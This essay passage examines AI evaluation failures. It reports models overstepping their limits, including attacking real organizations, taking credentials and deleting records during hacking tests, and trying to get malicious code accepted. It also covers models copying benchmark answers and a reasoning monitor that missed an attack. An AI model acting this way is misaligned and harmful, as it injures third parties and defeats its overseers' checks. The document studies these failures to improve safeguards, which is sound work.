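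Excluding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. In the example, this is equivalent to giving model A 10 passes out of 20. The assumption fails if models mostly look up answers when they are stuck, because the excluded tasks are then harder than average and the score comes out too high. The two models' scores also no longer cover the same tasks. Dropping the 20 tasks for both models would solve that problem, but model B's score would then depend on which tasks model A cheated on.

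Of the three options, only repeating the runs measures what the model can do without access to the answer. It costs more, and it may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model or the evaluator can't repair the task. Repairing the task can change scores substantially. According to NIST, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site where they had been finding answers to benchmark questions.

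If the fault affected every task, the evaluator should repeat all the runs, because it has probably not found every invalid one. Suppose it found 20 copied answers using a scanner with 70% recall, and people confirmed each one. The true number is probably about 29, so if the evaluator repeated only those 20 runs, about nine copied answers would still count as passes.

Faults that lower scores need the same care. Repeating a run that crashed because of the evaluator's software is reasonable, since the crash is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if reviewers look for faults only among the failures, they will give some models another attempt at tasks they had fairly failed, while invalid passes stay in the score. Reviewers should check passes and failures in the same way, preferably without knowing which model produced each transcript.

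The best rule for handling runs in which a model cheated also depends on the claim being tested. Rerunning the task under tighter controls suits a claim about what the model can do. If the claim is that an agent completes work within its instructions, breaking them is a failure, and a rerun would hide it. METR discounts results obtained by cheating when it estimates time horizons, which cut its figure for GPT-5.4 by about half.

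An evaluator could publish a short rule for tests of ability. It would repeat any run affected by a fault in its own set-up, and the whole test if the fault could have affected every task. If it couldn't repeat a run, it would count the run as a failure and also report the score without it. Two people would have to agree that a run was invalid, and the report would state how many invalid runs each model had. In the example, readers would then see model A's score of 52% and the 20 copied answers that had first raised it to 60%.

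## Irregular's misconfigured cybersecurity tests

Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the US, tests AI models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, often before release. A fault in its hacking tests let models attack real organizations. The fault was similar to the open GitHub connection that spoiled Frontier's test of Kimi K3, but it did more damage.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because they want to know what the model itself can do. With the filters off, the main protection for everyone outside the simulated network is its isolation.

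### An open connection and a real company's name

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the machines the models reached during the exercise did have access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this, because neither had verified the setting.

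Irregular had also invented a company for the models to attack, and the company's name matched a real domain. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but its staff missed this little-known site. In a few runs, models had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead.

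The matching name did harm only because the connection was open. Two of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved the open connection but no matching name. In the three incidents, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations and took credentials. In the most serious one, they also reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

### Five accounts in six weeks

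On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests on July 23 for runs in which a model had got online, and it stopped all such tests that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organizations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

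According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its tests and attacked a real website. OpenAI published its account on August 4. Meta then disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems. Onyx Digital, a personal blog, dates the disclosure to August 5, and The Next Web (2026) dates it to August 6. Irregular deliberately waited for its clients to comment first. CyberScoop reports that Irregular posted its own account on a Friday, apparently August 14. On September 9, Anthropic revised its July account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

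| Account | Cause | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 30 | Misconfiguration, following a misunderstanding with Irregular | Three incidents, six runs |
| OpenAI, August 4 | Misconfiguration, and a name that matched a real domain | One incident, number of runs not given |
| Meta, August 5 or 6 | Misconfiguration | One model, one outside company |
| Irregular, mid-August | Unintended internet access, and a name that matched a real domain | One underlying issue, from one scenario |
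| Anthropic, September 9 | The same misconfiguration, with more weight on the models' conduct | Four incidents, seven runs |

The accounts agree that the connection should have been closed, but it is less clear why it was open. Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration, which would mean someone set up the network differently from the plan, and a misunderstanding, which would mean the two companies had different plans. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its clients. This suggests the two companies had never properly agreed on internet access.

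The companies also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular stresses that the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and that nobody told the models to attack the real domain. Anthropic stresses that its prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Both accounts can be true, since instructions can give a model a starting address without forbidding it to look elsewhere.

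Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic reported on July 30, and that this issue came from a single scenario. But Anthropic's three incidents each came from a different scenario. Irregular's description fits the tests with the matching name, which it mainly discusses, but not the other two incidents. Its summary alone would make the problem seem narrower than it was.

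The Next Web presented the three developers' cases as one failure at Irregular, but its summary of OpenAI's case described the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says was a separate incident.

### Reading transcripts or testing the connection

Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. Suppose a reviewer reads *n* transcripts at random and would recognize an affected run on sight. The calculation that Mohl and colleagues used for a clean sample, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 5%, applies here with *p* = 6/141,006, or about 1 in 23,500:

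*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 70,400

The reviewer would therefore have to read about 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about six years of full-time work. Ten minutes may be too little, because the model worked for 10 to 34 hours in each affected run, and Irregular says the trouble usually began after hundreds of turns.

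This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so that affected ones are scattered at random, but four of the six came from the same scenario. A reviewer who focused on that scenario would need far fewer transcripts, while one who focused on others could read more than 70,000 and find nothing. The formula also allows the same transcript to be drawn twice. Drawing without repeats from the 141,006 transcripts lowers the number needed to about 55,000, which is still far too many for people to read.

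Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Anthropic doesn't give the sample's size, but even a 10% sample would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of including at least one affected run.

The attacks were rare, but the open connection behind them wasn't. In an affected environment, it was there whether or not the model used it, so one direct test before the run would have revealed it:

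```
for each machine the model can use or reach:
    try a public website, a software registry
        and a numeric internet address
    if anything replies:
        stop and report "internet is open"
```

The evaluator has to run the test from every machine in the exercise. Anthropic says the fault affected machines that its models accessed during the evaluation, so a test run only from the machine where the model starts could miss it. The evaluator also has to repeat the test whenever the set-up changes. Even if the test shows that the environment is closed, a model could still escape through an unknown vulnerability, like the one OpenAI's models found. The models in Irregular's tests, however, didn't need to escape.

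If nobody runs the test, network records are the next best place to look. Irregular argues that these exercises are hard to monitor because a hacking test involves a lot of suspicious activity by design, and harmful incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This is a real problem when judging the model's actions from a transcript, but much less of one when checking network traffic. In an environment that should be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

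Checking names takes similarly little effort. Irregular now wants to recheck them before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the designers choose a name. An evaluator could also use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But these would make the target look less realistic, so a model might be more likely to notice the test.

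### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the models' dispositions. It had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a target, and they seemed to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

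The September assessment kept the earlier diagnosis of the test set-up but withdrew much of the defence of the models. Anthropic had restarted the models partway through the transcripts of the three original incidents and changed the evidence they saw, to test whether they would act differently.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, which suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

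Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it. The internal research model's decision to stop had been encouraging in July, but the model continued attacking in most of the restarted runs, so that decision may just have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. For evaluators, a transcript is good evidence of what a model did but weaker evidence of why. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too.

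The assessment also added an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem had begun at least three months earlier than Anthropic first reported. It disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had mentioned access to the database but not the deletions.

Anthropic had missed the January incident because its first search covered only transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, and it had already been wrong about which environments had internet access. It found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar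 or greater severity.

This was a good correction. Anthropic dated it, identified the claim that was wrong and explained why it had made that claim. The correction also went against Anthropic's interests, since blaming the set-up had made its models look better. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Irregular wrote in August that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the website was easy to break into. That is a fair comment on hacking skill, but Anthropic's experiments showed large differences between its models in how readily they would attack a target once they had reason to think it was real.

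### Requests for logs and an outside review

On August 10, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a request for Anthropic to answer questions and release the logs of the incidents. Anthropic replied on August 24 without releasing the logs. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked for full answers by September 15.

Casar asked some questions that any evaluator should be able to answer after a failure. He asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. He also asked whether the companies had collected network logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before July 23. The answers would help show whether the fault could have been found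 sooner. Casar observed that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Casar also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, and a separate safeguard in its coding product would have stopped two of them. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. This partly answers the objection, but Anthropic tested its own safeguards.

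In July, Anthropic said it was talking to METR about an independent review. By September 9 the two had signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In late November, four months after the first disclosure, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents, though the list is incomplete. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had published a METR review of its own incident by early September.

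METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn, which readers could mistake for the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal report by Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The terms for later METR assessments are better. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to employees'. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes but can still redact some categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

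Even so, redaction can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A similar report on the hacking incidents would be useful, but readers would have to take much of it on trust. Configuration records and network logs, with the victims' details removed, are probably easier to release than evidence about how Anthropic trains its models.

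### AISI's test with intended internet access

On August 4, AISI disclosed the incident in its own hacking test. The internet connection was a mistake in Irregular's tests, but AISI had deliberately allowed it so that agents could download tools and work more like real attackers. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but no technical control stopped them from attacking systems on the open internet. The prompt listed the permitted networks and several systems that were off limits, but AISI did not tell the agents how they could use the internet.

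A connection test would therefore have given the result AISI expected. AISI needed to control what the agents could do with the connection, and to have a person or an automated system monitor them as they used it.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. A person spotted the code and refused it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents stayed on the machines AISI gave them, and ComplexDiscovery rightly warns against calling this an escape.

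With ten affected runs in 122, a reviewer would need to read only about 35 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For Mythos 5, which had nine affected runs out of 43, about 13 transcripts would have been enough. Reading a small sample during the first day or two would probably have exposed the problem. But the runs were clearly not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Scores from the later runs would also be hard to interpret, since those agents had help that the earlier ones lacked.

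AISI detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for at least six months. AISI noticed its problem sooner partly because it was monitoring its network, although that monitoring wasn't designed to follow the test as it ran.

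Both cases included tasks that the agents had trouble completing as intended. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear solvable only by going beyond the limits set for the agent. In two of Anthropic's original three incidents, the model couldn't reach its simulated target. Running a known solution on the same set-up might have revealed these obstacles. It would not have prevented every violation, because some of AISI's agents broke the limits even with correct instructions.

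AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that tasks are solvable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by August 31, and it asks testers to follow a set of practices when they use such models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists these practices, which the company says it also follows internally.

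The tester should run the model in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the service that provides the model, and verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable, state the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and run a live monitor that can end the test.

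Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment. The prompt should read "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim about access becomes false. A model relying on that claim then has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

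The practices would have helped with the two cases to different degrees:

| Practice | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the internet is closed | Would have revealed the fault | Would have required an exception, since access was intended |
| Have the model look for ways out | Would probably have revealed the fault | Little help, since the connection was open by design |
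| Confirm that the task is solvable | Might have removed a reason to look elsewhere | Would probably have caught the faulty prompts |
| State the limits as instructions | Might have prevented some attacks | Might have prevented some actions |
| Monitor the run live | Could have stopped attacks early | Could have stopped actions early |

Anthropic's list omits one of Irregular's own remedies, checking the names of fictional targets. It also leaves most of the verification to testers themselves. A developer could ask for the output of the connection test before giving access to a model. This would take minutes and would not depend on either company's memory of what they had agreed.

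A ban on internet access can also make a test less informative. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a model tested offline may score lower than it would if an attacker used it. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits. That is reasonable for safety, but it gives the company whose model is being tested a say in how realistic the test can be. If an evaluator wanted internet access and did not get it, its report should state that the lack of access may have lowered the score.

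OpenAI had announced less. On August 4 it promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies risky tests, handles requests for internet access, sets rules for monitoring and stopping a run, and learns of incidents. These are the right subjects, but OpenAI had not yet set any specific conditions.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular also says it is expanding manual review and setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about security. It usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which is ample time to check for an internet connection but leaves little for a long review. It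 has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI plans to take part.

Other evaluators also checked their records. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident, which is a reason to wait for METR's update.

### How soon to disclose

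An evaluator has good reasons not to publish everything at once. Its victims may still be vulnerable: Irregular says the real website lacked several common security practices, so naming it could have invited further attacks. Transcripts may contain the victims' passwords and data. Contracts may entitle clients to confidentiality, and plaintiffs could use an admission of unauthorized access in a lawsuit. Early explanations are also more likely to be wrong, as Anthropic's was.

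Most of these reasons justify withholding details, but not keeping the incident secret. Anthropic protected the victims by omitting their names, and it published before it had reached the third organization. The risk of lawsuits affects the evaluator most, and victims who don't know about an intrusion can't change their passwords or look for damage. The evaluator should tell them first, as soon as it can identify them. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, after identifying the incidents. That is quick compared with the benchmark corrections, but a long time to wait for a company whose credentials someone else has.

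Irregular's delay has a weaker justification. It waited out of respect for its clients' own disclosure processes, which a testing company with confidential clients can hardly ignore. But it was best placed to see that the cases had a common cause, and until it published, readers had to infer that cause from separate announcements and press reports. Irregular could have issued a short notice on July 30 without identifying another client. The notice could have said that one of its environments had been open to the internet, that it had disabled the evaluation and that it was contacting everyone affected.

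The events of July are the strongest argument for disclosing errors quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a different failure. That search led to Irregular, and within a week OpenAI learned that its models had attacked a real website. If OpenAI had kept its first incident private until it had a complete explanation, Irregular's connection might have stayed open weeks longer. Anthropic's early account contained mistakes, but Anthropic also used it to announce an outside review, and found the January incident while collecting transcripts for that review.

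Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. An evaluator can't avoid all such suspicion, but it can reduce it by publishing routine details, such as the network setting, when it last checked that setting, and how many runs it has and hasn't searched. It should also mark its explanation of the cause as provisional. Anthropic said in July that its account reflected its current understanding, but it still drew a firmer conclusion about its models than the evidence allowed.

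Evaluators and developers can settle much of this before a test begins. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. A contract could also require the tester to notify, within a day, victims and every client that used the same environment, and allow the tester to publish a short notice without anyone's approval. In July 2026, Irregular warned OpenAI two days after Anthropic called Irregular.

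## How accredited testing laboratories catch and correct errors

During the incidents, Irregular and its clients had to work out whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Laboratories that test drinking water, blood or building materials have had written rules on these questions for more than 25 years, as part of ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistency of testing laboratories. ISO's catalogue entry for the current edition, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), shows that a review ending in February 2026 confirmed it.

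### Who checks the laboratory

A laboratory that wants others to trust its results asks an accreditation body to assess it against the standard. Britain has one national body, UKAS, according to the UK government's *UKAS accreditation logo and symbols*. The US has several, including NVLAP, which is part of NIST, and the non-profit A2LA.

Accreditation bodies in turn assess one another against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can sign a recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accredited reports as technically equivalent. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from two older organizations on January 1, 2026, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

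The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* gives the example of a Swiss test report that South Korea or the United States can accept without further testing. A Korean importer who doesn't know the Swiss laboratory relies on the Swiss assessors and on the foreign assessors who reviewed them. The assessors check whether the laboratory has the staff, equipment, methods and records to do such tests properly, but they don't normally repeat the test behind a particular report.

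Accreditation is recognition that an organization is competent to do particular work, while certification is written assurance that a product, process, person or service meets specified requirements, according to the trade publication Labmate Online. For example, a certification body may certify a kettle that passes a safety test, while an accreditation body recognizes the competence of the laboratory that tested it. Similarly, accrediting an AI evaluator would not certify any of the models it tests as safe.

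### Preventing wrong results

NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from Australia's accreditation body, summarizes the standard clause by clause. Clause 4.1 makes a laboratory responsible for its own impartiality. The laboratory must keep looking for pressures that could bias its results, such as its finances or its staff's relationships, and be able to show how it reduces them. Customers may still pay for tests. Under this clause, a laboratory would have to examine a relationship like Epoch AI's funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

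Under clause 7.2, a laboratory that adopts a standard method must verify that the laboratory can achieve the required performance. A laboratory that designs its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended range, must validate the method by measuring its performance and recording whether it suits the intended use. If the laboratory then changes the method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if necessary. An AI evaluator that re-runs an established benchmark is doing something closer to verification, while one that writes a new benchmark has to validate it.

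Clause 7.6 requires laboratories to evaluate measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. If the limit for lead in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre and a laboratory measures 10.5, plus or minus 1, the water may or may not be over the limit. A customer who wants a pass or fail verdict must therefore agree on a decision rule with the laboratory beforehand, such as failing the water only if the reading is above 11. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide how to score runs in which a model cheated.

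Under clause 7.7, the laboratory has to keep checking that its results are valid. It can test samples of known content, repeat tests, retest samples it has kept, or give staff blind samples that they can't tell from ordinary ones. The known samples need to be somewhat independent of the materials used to set up the instrument, or an error in those materials can go unnoticed. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 06/2024* (2024) describes UKAS guidance that drug-testing laboratories should use reference materials from separate sources where possible. In τ-bench, the reference solutions were not independent of the answer keys.

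Clause 7.11 also requires laboratories to check their calculations and to validate the software that manages their data before using it. METR's routine checks included no equivalent for its analysis code.

### When a laboratory has issued a wrong result

The table shows how each requirement applies once a laboratory discovers that it issued a wrong result. The clauses on impartiality, validation and uncertainty contain no separate procedure for this, so their rows describe what their ordinary duties imply.

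| Requirement | What the laboratory does | Who has to hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality (4.1) | Checks whether outside pressure played a part, and reduces the risk | Nobody outside, under this clause |
| Validation (7.2) | Repairs a faulty method and validates it again | Nobody outside, under this clause |
| Measurement uncertainty (7.6) | Recalculates the uncertainty and checks whether the conclusion still holds | The customer, if the report changes |
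| Monitoring of results (7.7) | Acts to prevent further wrong results | Nobody outside, under this clause |
| Complaints (7.9) | Investigates and decides what to do | The person who complained, whenever possible |
| Nonconforming work (7.10) | Assesses the effect on earlier results, and recalls work if necessary | The customer, where necessary |
| Corrective action (8.7) | Removes the cause and checks that the repair worked | Laboratory management, through its regular reviews |
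| Amended reports (7.8.8) | Issues a report identified as an amendment or replacement | The customer |

Suppose that on June 1 the water laboratory tests a sample known to contain 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and its instrument reads 8. The last correct check was on May 1. The laboratory takes the instrument out of service and begins its procedure for nonconforming work. IAEA's *Nonconformance management*, a training presentation, quotes clause 7.10, under which the laboratory may have to halt work, repeat it or hold back reports. The laboratory must also name who is responsible for these decisions and for allowing work to resume.

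The laboratory doesn't know when in May the instrument began to read low, so every result since May 1 is in doubt. One was a reading of 9 for a school's water, which the laboratory reported as within the limit. If the instrument was already reading 20% low that day, the true figure was 11.25. The laboratory has to tell the school, and it can retest the water if it kept some.

This search through earlier work is harder when records are incomplete or nobody knows which work the fault affected. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident for the second reason. A laboratory could make the same mistake, but it would at least have to assess the effect on earlier results and record the assessment.

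Corrective action deals with the cause of an error. The laboratory might find that a monthly check was too infrequent and switch to a daily one. It must also consider whether the same fault could occur elsewhere, such as in its other instruments, and later check whether the change worked.

The school then gets an amended report. Clause 7.8.8 requires the laboratory to clearly identify any changed information and, where appropriate, give the reason. A complete replacement needs its own identifier and a reference to the original. People in the field disagree on whether the replacement must also show what changed. European Accreditation's *Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* reports that the group maintaining the standard said it need not. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, thinks it must, because readers would otherwise miss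 relevant information. This second reading is more useful to the school, which might not notice that a 9 had become an 11.25. METR's changelog entry left a similar gap by omitting the size of the change.

The school could also have started the process by complaining. Any interested party can ask for a description of how the laboratory handles complaints. Someone who had no part in the original work must communicate or approve the outcome, so a one-person laboratory would have to bring in somebody from outside, as NATA points out.

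### Proficiency testing

The laboratory's own checks can share its mistakes, so clause 7.7 also requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. In proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same material to many laboratories and scores each result:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the value the organizer assigned to the material, and σ is the standard deviation used to judge the results. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more calls for action. If a laboratory's results are normally distributed around *X* with standard deviation σ, about 1 in 20 will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about 1 in 370 outside ±3.

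Suppose the organizer sends out water with an assigned value of 10 micrograms of lead per litre and sets σ at 0.8. Our laboratory, with its faulty instrument, reports 8:

*z* = (8 − 10) / 0.8 = −2.5

This is a warning, so the laboratory should look for the cause. An instrument reading 20% low would trigger a warning or worse in only about 69% of rounds if the laboratory's results also varied by σ from one round to the next. The outcome also depends on the choice of σ. With a σ of 1.2, the same result would score −1.7 and pass.

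The assigned value, *X*, can also be wrong. Some organizers of proficiency tests calculate it from the participants' own results, which hides any error that most of them share. AI models can similarly give the same wrong answer. *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing* lists problems with the test material among the faults that these exercises can reveal, along with clerical errors, poor methods, equipment trouble and staff mistakes.

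As a safeguard, the cancer-testing schemes studied in *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* (Tack, Schuuring and colleagues, 2018) excluded from their scores any sample for which more than a quarter of laboratories could not get a reliable result. But this rule also removes some samples that are merely difficult, which makes laboratories look better than they are on hard cases.

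### Synlab's drug-driving tests

Driving with more than a specified amount of certain drugs in the blood has been an offence in England and Wales since March 2015. Conviction depends on a laboratory measurement, so a small error near the limit can decide a case. Synlab, mainly a medical diagnostics company, tested 4,255 blood samples for such cases between April 2019 and December 2020, as a subcontractor to Key Forensic Services. It held UKAS accreditation for this work, except during a suspension in summer 2019. Police and prosecutors later had to withdraw all the results it had reported above the limit, except in cases that had already been dropped or had ended without a conviction.

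The Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* (2024) attributes Synlab's errors to a failure to apply a robust scientific method correctly and to ineffective quality control. Synlab's method for measuring THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, worked well in its initial validation but was not robust enough for some real cases. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Review of drug driving samples analysed by Synlab Laboratory Services Limited* (2021), staff sometimes applied the criteria for accepting a result inconsistently. Synlab also had little experience of this work and too little capacity for it. The reviews found no sign that anyone had manipulated the data.

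UKAS had reason to be careful when it accredited Synlab for a wider range of drugs in December 2018. Its *Technical Bulletin LAB 51 Laboratories Performing Analysis of Toxicology Samples* (2021) says that it reviewed every accredited laboratory in the field that year, after doubts about the integrity of toxicology data had led to withdrawn court cases and criminal prosecutions. An independent adviser to the Regulator later criticized the operating procedures used for Synlab's accreditation for lack of detail.

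Accreditation produced an early warning in June 2019, when UKAS found that Synlab was not fully carrying out its procedures for duplicate tests and quality-control samples. Synlab voluntarily suspended its accreditation for the affected tests. A consultant hired by Key judged the methods sound in theory, and UKAS restored the accreditation in August with a narrower scope. In July 2020, UKAS carried out its next assessment remotely because of the pandemic and did not examine the drug-driving work.

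Key had its own doubts and sent Synlab blind samples to which it had added drugs. The results revealed differences in how Synlab decided whether to accept a measurement. Synlab investigated, attributed the problem to one member of staff and updated its procedures. Sending blind samples was the right kind of check, but Synlab's explanation of the problem was too narrow.

An expert working for a defendant exposed the failure in November 2020, after finding problems in a batch of Synlab's results. In a 2021 statement, the police chiefs credited Synlab with identifying the problems, but the Regulator later reported in more detail that Synlab raised them after the expert's referral and discussions with Key. The expert had access to the laboratory's data and a strong reason to look for mistakes, but nobody had a similar reason to challenge the 2,181 results that showed no drugs or a level below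 the limit.

Key stopped sending samples on December 10, 2020, and Synlab suspended its work and its accreditation. Sorting out the old results took two more years. Laboratories could not repeat the tests, because Synlab had destroyed many samples after testing, as was normal practice, and drugs in the remaining blood had probably degraded. Key instead reviewed the raw data from every case. It raised 75 formal queries with Synlab and concluded that it could not reliably tell which results met the required standard. Key had a stake in the outcome because it had passed some of those results to the courts, but an independent check commissioned by the Regulator agreed with its findings.

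In January 2023, the NPCC (2023) announced the outcome:

| Result or case | Samples |
|---|---|
| No drugs, or a level reported below the limit | 2,181 |
| Case discontinued or no conviction | 296 |
| Reported above the limit, now withdrawn | 1,778 |
| Total | 4,255 |

Not all of the 1,778 withdrawn results were necessarily wrong. Key was able to retest 97 samples and found 15 above the limit. The other 82 may well have been above it before the drugs broke down. The Regulator considered all of Synlab's drug-driving analyses unreliable, so some drivers reported as below the limit may also have been above it.

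The Crown Prosecution Service promised to contact everyone whose result had been withdrawn. UKAS retroactively withdrew the accreditation for the whole period. Reviewers had withdrawn some results in early 2021, but other people waited more than two years to learn that the evidence against them was unreliable. The Regulator's adviser recommended telling the justice system immediately whenever wrong results are likely.

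The adviser also recommended proficiency tests at least every three months, and suggested disguising some samples as real cases. Synlab had taken part in outside proficiency testing, but its results gave the adviser only limited confidence in its casework. UKAS now reviews a laboratory three months after restoring its accreditation in such circumstances. The Regulator has promised stricter rules for the tests and a shared proficiency scheme, and wants UKAS to report every suspension. UKAS accredits laboratories for particular tests, so a laboratory can lose accreditation for some and keep it for others. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) still lists Synlab for workplace drug analysis, for example.

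### Whether accreditation lowers error rates

Tack and colleagues provide the best evidence among these studies. They compared how accredited and other laboratories performed between 2010 and 2016 on cancer tests, which look for genetic changes and other markers that help doctors choose a treatment. In each round, all the laboratories received the same samples, so the researchers could count wrong answers. In the table, 1 means no difference, and 0.5 would mean that accredited laboratories made half as many errors. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

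| Marker and method | Wrong results | Inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|
| *KRAS* and *NRAS* gene variants | 0.66 | 1.85* |
| *EGFR* gene variants | 0.55* | 1.22 |
| *ALK*, fluorescent probes | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ALK, antibody staining | 0.88 | 0.21* |
| *ROS1*, fluorescent probes | 0.90 | 2.37* |
| ROS1, antibody staining | 0.90 | Too few to compare |

Accredited laboratories made fewer errors in all six rows, but the difference was significant only for *EGFR*. The rows are not independent, because the same laboratory could take part in several schemes. On two tests, accredited laboratories were more likely to fail to reach a conclusive result. Tack and colleagues interpret the *ROS1* result as greater caution, but those laboratories may have had more trouble with the test.

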